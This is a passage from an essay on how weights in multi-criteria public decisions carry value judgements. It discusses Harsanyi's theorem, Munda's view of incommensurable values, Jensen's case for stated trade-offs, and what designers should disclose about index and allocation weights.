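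But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. One observer could count a job seeker's and an employer's utilities equally, while another counted the employer's nine times as much. Both could satisfy all three conditions. The size of a unit of utility is also arbitrary. Multiplying the employer's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves every ranking unchanged. "Equal weights" therefore has no clear meaning until someone decides how a gain for one person compares with a gain for another.

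One of economist Amartya Sen's main objections, as d'Aspremont and Mongin explain it in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, is that utilitarianism needs weights that don't depend on the particular utility functions being added, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide them. They get equal weights by considering many possible utility scales and adding a condition called anonymity, under which swapping two people's utility levels makes no difference overall. Anonymity is attractive, but it is a moral principle, and it assumes that the same number means the same thing for both people.

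Sen also questioned whether Harsanyi's utilities measure well-being. The job seeker's 0.7 might show how she feels about risk rather than how much the job would improve her life. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so he was entitled to give it one. Yet she accepts that his theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, which leaves the weights open. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) also defend the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism. They begin with a utilitarian sum for options without risk and show that any observer who meets the theorem's conditions must use a weighted variant of that sum, but they too leave the weights open.

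Comparing gains between people may still be possible. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng argues for such comparisons using the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If researchers could count these increases, they would have a common unit. Giving each increase the same weight would still be a moral choice, because someone could reasonably give more weight to increases for people who are badly off.

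Designers of practical systems often compare different people's utilities without discussing the comparison, as the Boston researchers did when they rescaled every parent's ratings to the same range. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify that step, and it doesn't apply to weights on criteria such as efficiency and distance, which aren't anyone's utility.

### Values without a common measure

Some philosophers and economists hold that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure them. Munda (2012), in *Beyond GDP*, draws on the philosopher Peter Geach's observation that the meaning of "good" depends on the noun it describes. A red car is also a red vehicle, but a good car may be a poor means of transport in a crowded old town. Likewise, a country can have a good income and a bad environment without having any single quantity of goodness. Munda concludes that people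 can still compare options rationally, but not by converting everything into one unit.

In *Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation*, Munda (2002) applies this view to public decisions. He argues that weighting criteria means weighting groups in society, and he rejects averaging weights collected from participants, partly because people can't always speak freely. In focus groups about expanding a ski resort in the Catalan Pyrenees, some residents hid their opinions because they feared for their jobs or feared being shunned by their neighbours. Munda proposes deriving weights from a few clear ethical positions and showing how the ranking changes under each. For the three vacancies, one position might treat all four stakeholders as equals, while another might put the job seeker's interests first.

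Munda also wants weights to express importance instead of rates of exchange, which requires a different formula. One such formula compares options in pairs and adds up the weights of the criteria on which each option scores better. With equal weights, C beats both A and B by 75% to 25%, and B beats A by the same margin. The order is therefore C, B, A, the reverse of what the weighted sum gives with the same scores and weights.

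The effect can be large in real data. Munda describes a test on the 2005 Environmental Sustainability Index, which ranked 146 countries on 21 equally weighted indicators. Switching to a formula without compensation moved 43 countries by more than ten places. Indonesia, which had some very poor scores, fell from 75th to 114th, while Azerbaijan rose from 99th to 61st. But the formula doesn't account for the size of most differences. C would beat A by 75% to 25% even if it led by only one point on three criteria and trailed by 100 points on efficiency.

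Munda would also show the conflicts between groups separately from the ranking by criteria. He used a method called NAIADE for this in Troina, a Sicilian town of about 10,000 people where interest groups were in dispute over water. Keeping the existing arrangements came near the bottom of the ranking by criteria. The separate analysis showed that some groups also rated this option low, but the others rated it medium or high, and they included almost all the powerful ones. A single total could have hidden the reason why a poor policy survived. The option that came top was an information campaign, and the mayor took up the idea with a public exhibition on water. (He lost the next election.)

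A centre that recommends A over C still accepts lower scores on three criteria in exchange for a higher score on efficiency, even if it considers the criteria incommensurable. If Munda is right, there is no correct rate for this exchange, which strengthens the case that the centre has made a value judgement.

### Jensen's case for a stated trade-off

Leaving conflicts between objectives visible but unresolved can make decision-makers unaccountable. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the American economist Michael Jensen argued that a company can't maximise several things at once unless somebody states how to trade them off. Managers told to serve customers, employees, suppliers and investors can defend almost any decision by naming whichever group gained from it. Nobody can show that they have failed, so they are free to pursue their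 own interests. Jensen wanted companies to have one objective, their long-run market value.

A mayor with two tables, one ranking the options by criteria and one showing what each group wants, can follow either and cite it as the reason. The same problem arises when an employment centre promises to balance efficiency, choice, skills and accommodation but never says how.

But Jensen's argument supports stating the trade-off more than it supports choosing market value. He accepted that a company could write down a function that combines several goods, and a published weighted sum is such a function. Maximising market value also implies weights, since harm to an employee or a neighbour counts only as far as it affects investors' returns. And a public organ network has no market value to maximise.

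Munda focuses mainly on how people choose the weights, and Jensen on how anyone can check that choice afterwards, so a public body could follow both. The lung committee came close to doing so when it compared how two approaches would affect different patients, voted, and published a formula with explicit trade-offs.

### Disclosure or disguise

When weights are published, people can criticise the value judgement behind them. When the OPTN's board raised the efficiency weight for lungs, patient groups knew what had changed and could argue against it.

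But percentages can also make a judgement look like a technical result. Maggino observes that people often present constructing indicators as a technology that needs specialist training, although the process is far from objective. According to the JRC's *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, composite indices often contain trade-offs that are difficult to discern. Even the publisher of an index can overlook them. The United Nations Development Programme wrote in its 2005 Human Development Report that gains in income or education cannot compensate for losses in life expectancy, but Decancq and Lugo point out that its own index allowed them to.

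Publishing the weights therefore exposes the judgement only if people can also see how the weights affect decisions. The table lists what else designers need to disclose, with an example of what the percentages alone left out.

| Disclosure | What the weights alone didn't show |
|---|---|
| Rating scales, including their ends and curves | Patients with blood type O first got only 9% of the points available for blood type |
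| Rates of exchange in ordinary units | A year of life expectancy counted for $7,000 in Belgium and $300 in Côte d'Ivoire |
| The formula and any floors | A job with no accommodation could be the second choice for a disabled job seeker |
| Objectives that the designers considered and left out | Boston gave no weight to avoiding disruption |
| Who chose the weights, and who disagreed | The professionals in Villafranca advised on them, apparently without job seekers |
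| Results for each group, under the chosen weights and credible alternatives | Doubling the weight on urgency would have meant 29 fewer deaths on the lung waiting list |

Maggino asks for part of the last item when she says that researchers should report the results other reasonable methods would have given. Results in ordinary units are easier to understand than percentages, though designers could fairly object that publishing only code and formulas would confuse people. Boston's families could judge the new schedule as soon as they saw their own school's start time, without knowing the weights. If the district had published draft times during its consultation, families could have objected before it settled the weights.
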